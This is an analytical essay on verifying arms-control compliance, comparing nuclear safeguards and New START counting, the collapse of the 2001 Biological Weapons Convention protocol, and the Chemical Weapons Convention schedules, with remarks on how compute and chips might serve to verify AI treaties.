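# Verifying treaty compliance when the controlled item keeps changing: biological weapons, chemical weapons and AI

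## What verification checks, and why some items can be counted

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement. States have built it into treaties on nuclear missiles, civil nuclear power and chemical weapons, and researchers now propose it for artificial intelligence (AI). How well it can work depends a good deal on the controlled item, which is the thing or activity that the agreement limits. Missile silos are easier to verify because they stay in place for decades and resemble little in civilian life, so inspectors can count them. Microbes, industrial chemicals and AI models are harder because they are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and forbidden uses, and because people keep making new kinds. Negotiators failed to agree on a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001, and the chemical weapons treaty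 relies on lists of chemicals that its members have to revise.

### Purposes and tools

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programmes to check that no state diverts material from them into bombs. Its inspectors try to catch a diversion early, and the agency expects the risk of early detection to deter states from trying. How early they need to catch it depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components. The agency estimates in its 2022 safeguards glossary that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days with plutonium metal, one to three months with spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors. Inspectors plan their visits around those times, so plutonium metal needs much closer watching than fresh reactor fuel.

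Verification also reassures other governments. The IAEA offers them "credible assurances" but concedes that it cannot give absolute ones. The inspected state can benefit too. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage. But *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) found in the diplomatic record that they also saw an advantage: inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

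Verification usually starts with a declaration, a party's formal report of its relevant sites, stocks or activities. Inspectors then make routine visits to the declared sites to check whether the report is accurate. States look for undeclared sites with national technical means, their own remote ways of watching others, such as satellites. Some treaties also let a party demand a challenge inspection of another party it suspects of a violation. Because almost any visit can expose secrets unrelated to the treaty, negotiators write rules for managed access, which let the host shield those secrets, for instance by covering equipment.

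Checking declarations alone is not enough. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that before the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. The agency then set out to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model protocol that gave inspectors more information and wider access. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system for non-proliferation, for US–Russian arms limits or for nuclear test bans. This record is limited evidence, because it would omit any violation that nobody caught and because these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation.

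### Counting plutonium

Inspectors measure kilograms of plutonium and uranium as a proxy for what the agreement is meant to prevent, which is a nuclear bomb. The material is a very good proxy because, as Baker explains, getting it is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon. It is also rare and gives off radiation, which makes it unusually easy to track.

The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). It defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that this is not the minimum a bomb requires, though people often think it is. The figure allows for losses in conversion and manufacture.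 It sets a goal for inspectors, who should be able to conclude that no one has diverted that much from a facility over an accounting period.

They do it with bookkeeping. For each facility and period, the inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, takes in 60 kg and ships out 50 kg. According to its records, it should then hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 102 kg, they can tell that 8 kg, or one significant quantity, is missing, even if they saw nobody take it.

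Where the material is in separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Plants that handle powders and liquids never get exactly zero, because every measurement has an error. For a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects an error of about 1%. In the example that is 1.6 kg at most, so a gap of 8 kg stands out. But in a plant that handles 800 kg in the period, the expected error is itself 8 kg, so someone could take enough for a bomb without exceeding that error. The agency therefore uses seals and surveillance as well as the books, and its glossary lists diversion *into* the unaccounted-for material as a known method of concealment.

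The method depends on the fact that when a kilogram of plutonium leaves a place, that place has a kilogram less.

### Counting missiles and warheads

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, entered into force in 2011 and counted weapons directly. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), each side could have 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, whether deployed or not. The limit on launchers was meant to stop a country from "breaking out", as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* puts it, by keeping spare launchers that it could quickly bring into service.

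Even here, the numbers depended partly on convention. "Deployed" roughly meant ready to launch, so warheads in storage did not count. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The ceilings did not cover shorter-range "tactical" weapons. The negotiators limited the part of the arsenal that each side could check, and backed the limits with up to 18 on-site inspections a year and data exchanges every six months.

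New START expired on February 5, 2026, despite its good counting rules. Russia had offered to respect the central limits informally for another year, and Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally replied. The United States objected to what the count left out. A senior State Department official called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", and Washington also wanted limits on China's growing arsenal. The treaty's inspections and data exchanges ended with it, as SAN noted in *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, though in practice the inspections had stopped in 2020. Ten months later, negotiations on a successor had still not begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). A meeting of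 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents on November 19 produced only a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks.

Verification as thorough as New START's is unusual. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification provisions are. New START got about 57, and the Biological Weapons Convention about 19. The team chose the weights during a two-day research event, so the exact scores deserve little trust, but the gap is wide. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), by a second team at the same event, classifies 128 agreements made since 1817 and finds that nearly 40% had no oversight.

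### Why states refuse to be watched

States seldom agree to inspection, which is puzzling if inspectors can detect cheating and arms races are expensive for both sides. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see other things, and knowing about some of them would help an enemy.

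Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. For a deal to hold, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state does better by complying. The minimum level of monitoring is higher when the weapon is quick to build or would shift the balance of power a lot, which is why a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. But more monitoring also reveals more about the first state's defences, and above some maximum level the second state would do better to use that knowledge than to keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring works. Without the maximum, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two states could agree to as much inspection as they needed.

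Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his life. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived, and the CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

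Negotiators can sometimes limit how much inspectors need to see. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Some treaties have needed no inspectors. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspection clauses, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could follow the work.

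Vaynman and Volpe extend the argument by asking which technologies make the trade-off severe. They rated 24 technologies on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and on how widely armed forces and the economy use them. The first determines how much monitoring a treaty needs, and the second determines how much else an inspector would see.

| Military and civilian uses | Spread of the technology | Examples | What states agreed to |
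|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few uses | Long-range missiles from 1970 | Limits checked by satellite, later also by inspection |
| Easy to tell apart | Many uses | Warships, combat aircraft | Limits with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | Few uses | Production of nuclear material | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Many uses | Cyber weapons, drones, space technology from 1970 | Almost nothing |

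They call the last combination a "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons illustrate the difficulty. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the banned list. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much about American satellites.

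The two papers, which share an author, disagree about why a proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964 but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the rockets themselves had changed. By the late 1960s military missiles were going into underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, and a 1971 American intelligence estimate emphasized such differences. Both changes probably helped, but the second explanation matters because it implies that an item can become easier or harder to verify even when the inspectors' tools stay the same.

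Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Their data don't support so strong a claim, because they excluded technologies that merely enable or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these. Their reasoning may still hold, but they have not tested it on anything much like AI. They suggest avoiding the problem by restricting what states do with a technology instead of what they possess, but other states would then learn of a violation only after the harm.

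### What there is to count in AI

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that anyone who has them can copy as a file. Developers set these numbers by training the model. In the first stage, a computer predicts the next piece of a text, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Post-training is everything after that stage, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the weights to favour attempts that score well. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original run. Compute means computing power, which engineers count in operations performed or in chip-hours.

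The plutonium plant's bookkeeping does not work on model weights, because someone who copies the file leaves the original in place and the opening and closing stocks still match. Baker is more hopeful about chips, which are physical objects. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors might verify rules on training by checking them. Baker thinks this could be about as hard as the verification states managed in the nuclear case, provided that engineers first develop ways to check a chip without exposing the data on it, and that governments set up a modest system early that they can extend later.

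Vaynman and Volpe doubt that anyone could tell a military AI system from a civilian one without reading its code. This conflicts less than it seems to with Baker's proposal, which is to check how developers train large models, whatever the models are for. That check helps only as long as compute is a decent proxy for the danger. Baker notes that any compute threshold would ideally change as algorithms become more efficient and developers need less compute to reach the same capability.

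We can compare such different cases by asking what each agreement forbids, what inspectors measure in its place, who updates that measure, and what a check reveals and to whom.

Compliance is fairly easy to verify in civil nuclear programmes. The non-proliferation treaty forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors measure uranium and plutonium. The list of materials has needed little updating. In 1999 the IAEA's board considered two more elements, neptunium and americium, judged that they posed less risk, and arranged for states to send information about them voluntarily. The inspectors work for an international agency and learn a lot about a country's reactors but very little about its army. New START inspections were more sensitive because each government sent its own inspectors to the other's nuclear bases.

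## The failed verification protocol for biological weapons, 1995 to 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, and it has no inspections. States signed it in 1972 and it took effect in 1975. From 1995 to 2001, about 55 governments negotiated a supplementary treaty, the protocol, which would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The talks collapsed in July 2001, when the United States rejected the chairman's 218-page compromise text. Participants and observers have disagreed ever since about whether that decision prevented a workable system or ended a negotiation that would have failed anyway.

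### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I of the convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". It doesn't list specific agents or set quantity limits, so a flask of anthrax bacteria that is legal in a vaccine laboratory can be illegal in the building next door if it has no peaceful purpose there.

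Analysts call a ban of this kind a general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from Geneva by Richard Guthrie, explains that the ban covers everything relevant to the convention unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The ban therefore needs no updating and already applies to undiscovered pathogens. But whether an item is banned depends on what its holder intends, which an inspector cannot measure.

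The convention left enforcement to its members. A government that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto. Later conferences asked members to report on certain biological activities, but the reports are voluntary and patchy.

This did little to restrain a state that meant to cheat. Russia inherited a Soviet weapons programme that *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) calls "massive". In 1979 anthrax broke out near an illicit Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had done offensive work there. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* notes that South Africa also ran a secret programme. Iraq's became known in the 1990s.

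American and British officials visited four suspect Soviet sites in January 1991, but their hosts kept them out of key areas. The three governments formalised mutual visits in 1992, and that November Western observers joined a Russian inquiry into a St Petersburg institute but found the inquiry superficial. Visitors to four more sites in 1993 and 1994 were also kept out of key areas, and by 1996 the governments had abandoned the process. The visits did not settle whether the suspicions were correct, even though the visitors knew which sites they suspected and Russia's president had admitted to a programme.

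### VEREX and the 1994 mandate

At the convention's 1991 review conference, several governments wanted to negotiate inspections. The United States blocked negotiations, arguing that no international system could verify compliance. As a compromise, the conference set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", according to the terms of reference quoted in *The Emerging Protocol to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Littlewood, 1999). VEREX considered on-site inspections as well as measures that need no visit, such as monitoring scientific publications and trade data. Ward, deputy head of the American delegation to the later talks until February 2001, dismisses its results as vague and inconclusive.

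American policy changed under President Bill Clinton. His administration also doubted that anyone could verify the convention, but it thought a protocol could still deter violations by making biological work more open. Deterring violations this way is an easier standard to meet than catching violators, and much of the later dispute was about which standard to apply.

In September 1994 a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument. Under the group's mandate, compliance measures should apply to all relevant facilities and activities, be reliable and cost-effective, and be "as non-intrusive as possible" (Dando and Whitby 2025). It is hard to cover every relevant site with little intrusion when those sites account for much of a country's work in biology.

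Western governments mainly wanted the compliance measures, but the conference worked by consensus, so the mandate also included other aims. Russia would agree only if the group also worked on "definitions of terms and objective criteria". The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries that worked with China in these talks, insisted on measures to carry out Article X, which promises trade and scientific cooperation for peaceful purposes.

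### How the composite text would have worked

From 1997 the negotiators worked on a "rolling text", which marked disputed wording with square brackets and grew to 343 pages. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Proposals for Further Consideration by the Chairman and Friends of the Chair* (1999), one part of that text, still had brackets around even the section headings for lists of agents, equipment and thresholds. On March 30, 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Toth, proposed his own compromise, which became known as the composite text.

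Under this text, states would have had to declare sites that met certain conditions, known as triggers, which included biodefence work and work with listed agents. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) expected a typical developed country to declare only tens of sites and to reveal no confidential commercial information in doing so. The three were academics, two of them at the University of Bradford, who had followed the talks closely and supported the protocol.

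A new international organisation would have analysed the declarations and occasionally sent staff to visit declared sites chosen at random. These "transparency visits" were meant to encourage accurate declarations and did not require any suspicion about the site. If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, the organisation could have written to the state, then held a consultative meeting and, if doubts remained, sought a clarification visit.

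Investigations were meant for suspected violations, and their supporters expected them to be extremely rare. Investigators could go to a particular facility, or into the field to examine an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease. The negotiators argued for years over who could stop an investigation. Under a "green light" rule, it would go ahead only if three-quarters of the voting members approved, so a suspected state with a few allies could easily block it. Under a "red light" rule, it would go ahead unless three-quarters objected, so the state would need a large majority on its side to block it.

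Pearson and colleagues compared the composite text with what states already had:

| Task | With the composite text | With the convention alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting relevant sites | Mandatory declarations, with measures to make states submit them | Voluntary reports, patchy where states make them at all |
| Checking the reports | Analysis by staff and random visits | Nothing |
| Resolving doubts about a report | Letters, a meeting, then a visit | Nothing |
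| Pursuing a suspected violation | Consultations, then an investigation of a facility or in the field | Consultations or a complaint to the Security Council; possibly a UN field investigation, if the state concerned invites it |

### The American objections

Ambassador Donald Mahley, the American special negotiator, announced the rejection in Geneva on July 25, 2001. He said the United States could not support the text even with changes, because the approach itself was wrong. The State Department's information service published his full statement as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (USINFO, 2001).

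His main argument was that no list of the relevant sites would stay complete. He estimated that the sites in the United States alone numbered in "the thousands, if not the tens of thousands", and said that their number and locations changed often and irregularly. He contrasted this with the chemical industry, where economics confines the production of key ingredients to a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. If inspectors find an undeclared plant of this kind, that alone is suspicious. In biology, almost any facility of some size could be turned to weapons work, so the lack of a declaration would mean little.

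The protocol would therefore have covered an almost random selection of the relevant sites, and its staff would have visited a random selection of those. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also have been in the countries least likely to be building weapons, because those countries have most of the world's biological facilities.

He also thought the visits would do harm. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country that had described one in the talks, and full declarations could show an enemy what the country could defend against. Companies had secrets that were hard to shield because they looked ordinary. A plant's overall capacity reveals the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment may explain its efficiency. The draft let a host protect such information, but a host that did so often might look guilty.

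This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Mahley went further and said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful, accurate or complete information.

### A sample of a sample

An example with invented numbers shows how Mahley's argument works. Suppose that there are 10,000 relevant sites, that states declare 500 of them, and that inspectors visit 50 of the declared sites each year. One of the 10,000 hides a weapons programme, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Its chance of a visit in a given year is

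(500 ÷ 10,000) × (50 ÷ 500) = 5% × 10% = 0.5%.

Making 100 visits a year would raise the chance to only 1%. Visiting every declared site every year would raise it to only 5%, because 95% of the relevant sites are not on the list. Pearson and colleagues presented the short list as a merit because it spared most laboratories any paperwork. If Mahley's count was right, it was also a weakness, because a country that declared 50 sites out of 10,000 would have covered only 0.5% of them.

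But a violator who had read the protocol would use an undeclared site, where the chance of a random visit would be zero. Supporters could answer that the triggers for declaration cover the places that matter most. If a weapons programme needs a facility that meets a trigger, its owners must either declare it and face a 10% chance of a visit each year, or hide it and break the protocol. A defector or spy who revealed the hidden site would expose a clear violation, and nobody would have to prove what the site was for. This argument assumes that a weapons programme needs such a facility, but Ward thinks it could make enough agent for a devastating attack with small equipment in a single room. If he is right, no workable set of triggers would cover it.

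Inspectors might not notice anything even once they arrived. Ward points out that nearly all the equipment has civilian uses, and that a state no longer needs a stockpile. It can hold starter cultures, take over a legitimate plant when it decides to attack, and grow a substantial quantity within days. If inspectors recognised a hidden programme one time in five, the yearly chance of catching the violator in the example would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%. If they also wrongly suspected one innocent site in a hundred, they would raise a false alarm about every two years, or about 500 for each real discovery.

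These figures apply only to the random visits, which were not designed to catch violators on their own. Nobody had good data on what trained visitors would notice, either. *Biological Weapons Convention: Once Again, GMP Compliance is Key*, an article with an author from the drug industry's trade association, describes a law Congress passed in November 1999 that called for trial visits to American companies while the talks were still going on. Critics later complained about the lack of such trials. After the talks collapsed, CSIS, a Washington think tank, published a report in which industry experts proposed techniques for monitoring plants like their own while protecting trade secrets. The experts evidently did not think the task hopeless, though proposing a technique is much easier than showing that it would catch someone who had prepared for the visit.

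### Why a fixed list or quantity looked dangerous

Inspections would have been easier if the protocol had said exactly which germs were forbidden, and in what amounts. Russia proposed something close to this in 1995, when it asked for definitions of more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". According to Ward, a Canadian delegate asked in reply whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention because it did not know what the words meant.

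Russia also wanted threshold quantities for each pathogen, below which a facility would count as compliant and above which it would come under suspicion. Russia wanted to treat the list of agents as a definitive list of the threats, although others were drafting it only to decide what states had to declare. Ward argues that these proposals would have created "safe harbors", meaning areas of weapons work that no one could legally challenge. He suspects that Russia wanted to protect a programme that was still running.

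Whatever Russia's motive, his objection is a good one. The quantity of bacteria a state has on the day of a visit is a poor guide to what it could soon have. Suppose the threshold for some bacterium were 10 grams. A laboratory that kept 5 grams for use in a weapon would be presumed innocent, and within days it could have far more. The nuclear inspectors' threshold of 8 kg of plutonium works because a state with 4 kg cannot grow the rest. Some quantities above a threshold would also be innocent, since a vaccine plant may need a lot of a dangerous organism.

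A definitive list has a similar defect, because it would omit any pathogen that scientists discovered or engineered after the negotiators finished. A state could then claim that the pathogen was legal, even though Article I already forbids making a weapon from it. Mahley gave this reason for refusing to fix the meaning of the convention's terms while the technology was changing "explosively".

Lists are much safer when they are used only to determine who has to report. If a germ is missing from such a list, inspectors miss some declarations, but the germ is still banned as a weapon. The United States had no objection to lists of this kind, and in October 1998 it proposed one covering human, animal and plant pathogens. The chemical weapons treaty uses lists in a similar way, alongside a general ban.

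Toth's text mostly avoided creating the safe harbours that Ward feared. Its definitions of "biological weapon" and "peaceful purposes" repeated the wording of Article I, and by Ward's account it gave only "some lip service" to thresholds. Russia complained that this failed to satisfy the mandate. The risk of safe harbours was therefore a much stronger reason to resist Russia's amendments than to reject Toth's text.

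John Bolton, an American under secretary of state, used the same phrase for a different argument in November 2001, when he said that the protocol would give violators a "stamp of approval" while they carried on in secret. The Bradford group replied in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) that violators would be unlikely to join, because the protocol would make exposure more likely. That answers Bolton, but if violators stayed out, the visits would go mostly to countries with nothing to hide, as Mahley had complained.

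### Explanations of the collapse

Ward thinks the talks would have failed whatever the United States did. He blames the 1994 mandate, which brought incompatible aims into a negotiation where any participant could block the result. The worst dispute, apart from the one over definitions, was about exports. Zelicoff, in *An Impractical Protocol*, sorts the convention's main provisions into arms control, scientific cooperation and restrictions on transfers, and the last two conflict. Western states restricted sales of biological equipment to countries they suspected, and coordinated these restrictions through an informal club, the Australia Group. Iran, India, Pakistan and China said the practice broke the promise in Article X. They proposed requiring exporters to grant a licence whenever the recipient state gave assurances of peaceful use. A panel of experts would have settled disputes by majority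 vote, and members would have had to abolish existing "discriminatory" export-control groups. Ward objects that a state could have defended a refusal only by showing the panel its secret intelligence on the buyer.

The reception of Toth's text in spring 2001 partly supports Ward. Russia and China demanded that he remove provisions for investigating suspicious outbreaks like the one at Sverdlovsk. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. On May 4 a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran asked to go back to the rolling text. But developing countries were divided. The Acronym Institute, reporting on the session, listed Brazil, Chile and South Africa among those that welcomed Toth's text.

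Other evidence suggests that the talks were close to agreement. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, wrote in June of that year that most of the governments that regularly took part were broadly ready to conclude. Pearson and colleagues report that when the group met again on July 23 and 24, speakers for over 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed the composite text as the basis for a final decision. Ward does not discuss this. Still, a government could accept the text as a basis and keep demanding changes, and under the consensus rule a few holdouts could have blocked it. Littlewood, who later wrote an insider's history of the talks, concluded in a passage quoted in Tucker's *Biological Weapons Breakdown* that the protocol "was not as close to completion as some post-collapse assessments actually claim". He also thought that some supporters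 had exaggerated the protocol's strength.

This seems a fair reading of the record, but it is weaker than Ward's claim that failure was inevitable. Ward recalls that in the chemical weapons talks, China and the more radical developing countries also attacked the chairman's text, but won concessions and let the treaty through. He says the discontent in 2001 was broader and more intense. No one can know whether the 2001 talks would also have ended in agreement, because the United States withdrew before the other countries had to decide whether to accept the text.

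The Bradford group argues that Washington made a mistake, that its objections were illogical and that several had no basis in the text. The United States had submitted only about 16 of the more than 450 working papers in the negotiations, and those showed little dissatisfaction with the whole approach. In 1994 it had itself proposed a mandatory system with short-notice on-site measures, and in 1998 it had joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. This is good evidence that American policy was inconsistent, but not that Mahley was wrong about the number of laboratories. Ward explains that the policy was inconsistent because factions in Washington fought from 1995 to 2000 over whether to imitate the chemical weapons treaty.

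The group has a better argument about the standard for judging the protocol. Mahley judged the text by whether it would uncover illicit activity, and they reply that the mandate does not mention this. They would compare the protocol with the convention alone, and by that standard it clearly offered more. Mahley had some basis for his test, since the mandate did refer to "possible verification measures". But the Clinton administration had entered the talks without expecting to verify anything in the strict sense. The change of government in January 2001 brought back the stricter standard of 1991.

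Some critics blame the drug industry. In a July 1998 position paper quoted by the BWPP, a network of civil society groups, the industry's American trade association warned that inspections risked "the potential loss of proprietary information" and damage to companies' reputations. According to the 1999 law, a single strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a company's investment, and losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. In February 1994, Russian officials had visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana as part of mutual visits among Russia, Britain and the United States. The State Department handled the visit poorly, and the industry became warier of international inspections.

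The companies' influence was partly indirect. They pressed for strong managed access, which weakened the proposed inspections and gave officials more reason to doubt that inspections would find anything. But the Defense Department and the CIA also had secret biodefence research to protect, and the government decided how much weight to give all these secrets. Mahley's argument about numbers would hold even if no company had anything to hide, but the risk to secrets probably made a weak protocol look worse than none. If the protocol had been merely useless, the United States could have signed it with little harm and avoided angering its allies.

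### The talks since 2001

Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001. On November 1, President George W. Bush proposed, among other things, that countries pass criminal laws against biological weapons work, oversee dangerous pathogens more strictly and set up a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. He did not propose mandatory declarations or routine visits.

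Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention "in all its aspects" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics. This group too works by consensus. Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the direction of the talks (*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, CBW Events, 2026).

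By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of their report, including almost all of the passage on verification. Under this modest plan, the 2027 review conference would set up another working group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification. In February the United States wanted to confine that discussion to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Others wanted it to cover the whole convention, including the promises on trade in Article X. Delegates also still disagree about export licences, which Guthrie considers probably the most challenging issue they face.

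The draft would also give the convention its first standing mechanism for scientific advice. A committee of up to 25 experts would report on new developments, and temporary groups could study particular topics. Any future list of triggers would need this advice to stay current, although the ban in Article I does not.

All of this is provisional, because no state has to stand by any paragraph if states don't agree on the whole report. The working group's final session is scheduled for December 7 to 11, 2026. *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

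In September 2025, US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system" (quoted in Fluegel 2025). NTI welcomed the idea as a promising step. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* was more critical, noting that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

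Without a plan, one can only say where such a system might help. VEREX had already considered monitoring publications and trade data, and AI could read far more of both than human analysts can. In the example above, it might let inspectors choose sites based on evidence instead of at random. If it made them ten times as likely to pick the violator's site, the chance of a visit there would rise from 0.5% to 5% a year. But most of the relevant sites would be undeclared, and the convention gives inspectors no right to enter any site. An AI system that learned from past weapons programmes could also miss new kinds, much as a fixed list would. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover the full range of threats, which now includes AI-enabled ones and attacks on agriculture and materiel.

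The speech also left open whether the United States would accept binding rules. Eleven months later, in August 2026, the American delegation in Geneva raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft's passage on verification.

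## How the chemical weapons treaty lists dual-use chemicals and updates the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, as the biological treaty does, but it also requires declarations and routine inspections, which the biological treaty's negotiators could not agree on. It took effect on April 29, 1997, and 193 states belong to it. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan do not. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international agency in The Hague, work from three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Member states changed these lists for the first time in 2019, after an attack with a nerve agent that was not on them.

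### The ban and the lists

Article II of the treaty, as published by the OPCW, defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit the purpose, so calling a tank of nerve agent a research sample would not exempt it. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

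Under this general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is presumed to be a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, according to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* Police may therefore use CS, a common tear gas, against rioters, but Article I forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. OPCW experts have visited Ukraine three times at its government's request and confirmed CS in several samples from the battlefield, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (March 2026).

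Inspectors can't measure purpose, which is also a problem for proposals to sort AI companies' work by what it is for. The schedules list chemicals, which inspectors can measure. Article II describes the listed chemicals as those that states have "identified for the application of verification measures", so an unlisted chemical is still illegal as a weapon. A state must also declare any chemical weapons it has, whether or not the chemicals are listed. The schedules mainly determine what peaceful users have to report.

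Listing also caps how much of the most dangerous chemicals a country may make and restricts trade with states outside the treaty. A country cannot justify having a listed chemical by calling it a riot control agent, because Article II excludes listed chemicals from that category.

### Thresholds and visits

The schedules rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no commercial use, including nerve agents, blister agents and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses, many of them precursors. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because many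 of these plants could switch to making more dangerous chemicals.

The thresholds below come from the British government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* and two parts of the treaty's inspection annex, *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, both on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The inspection counts come from Arias's statement.

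| Category | A site must declare above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Separate rules, with a national cap of 1 tonne | Declared facilities | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

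The figure is lower for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine because many chemical weapons contain these elements, so a plant that already handles them would need less conversion to make weapons.

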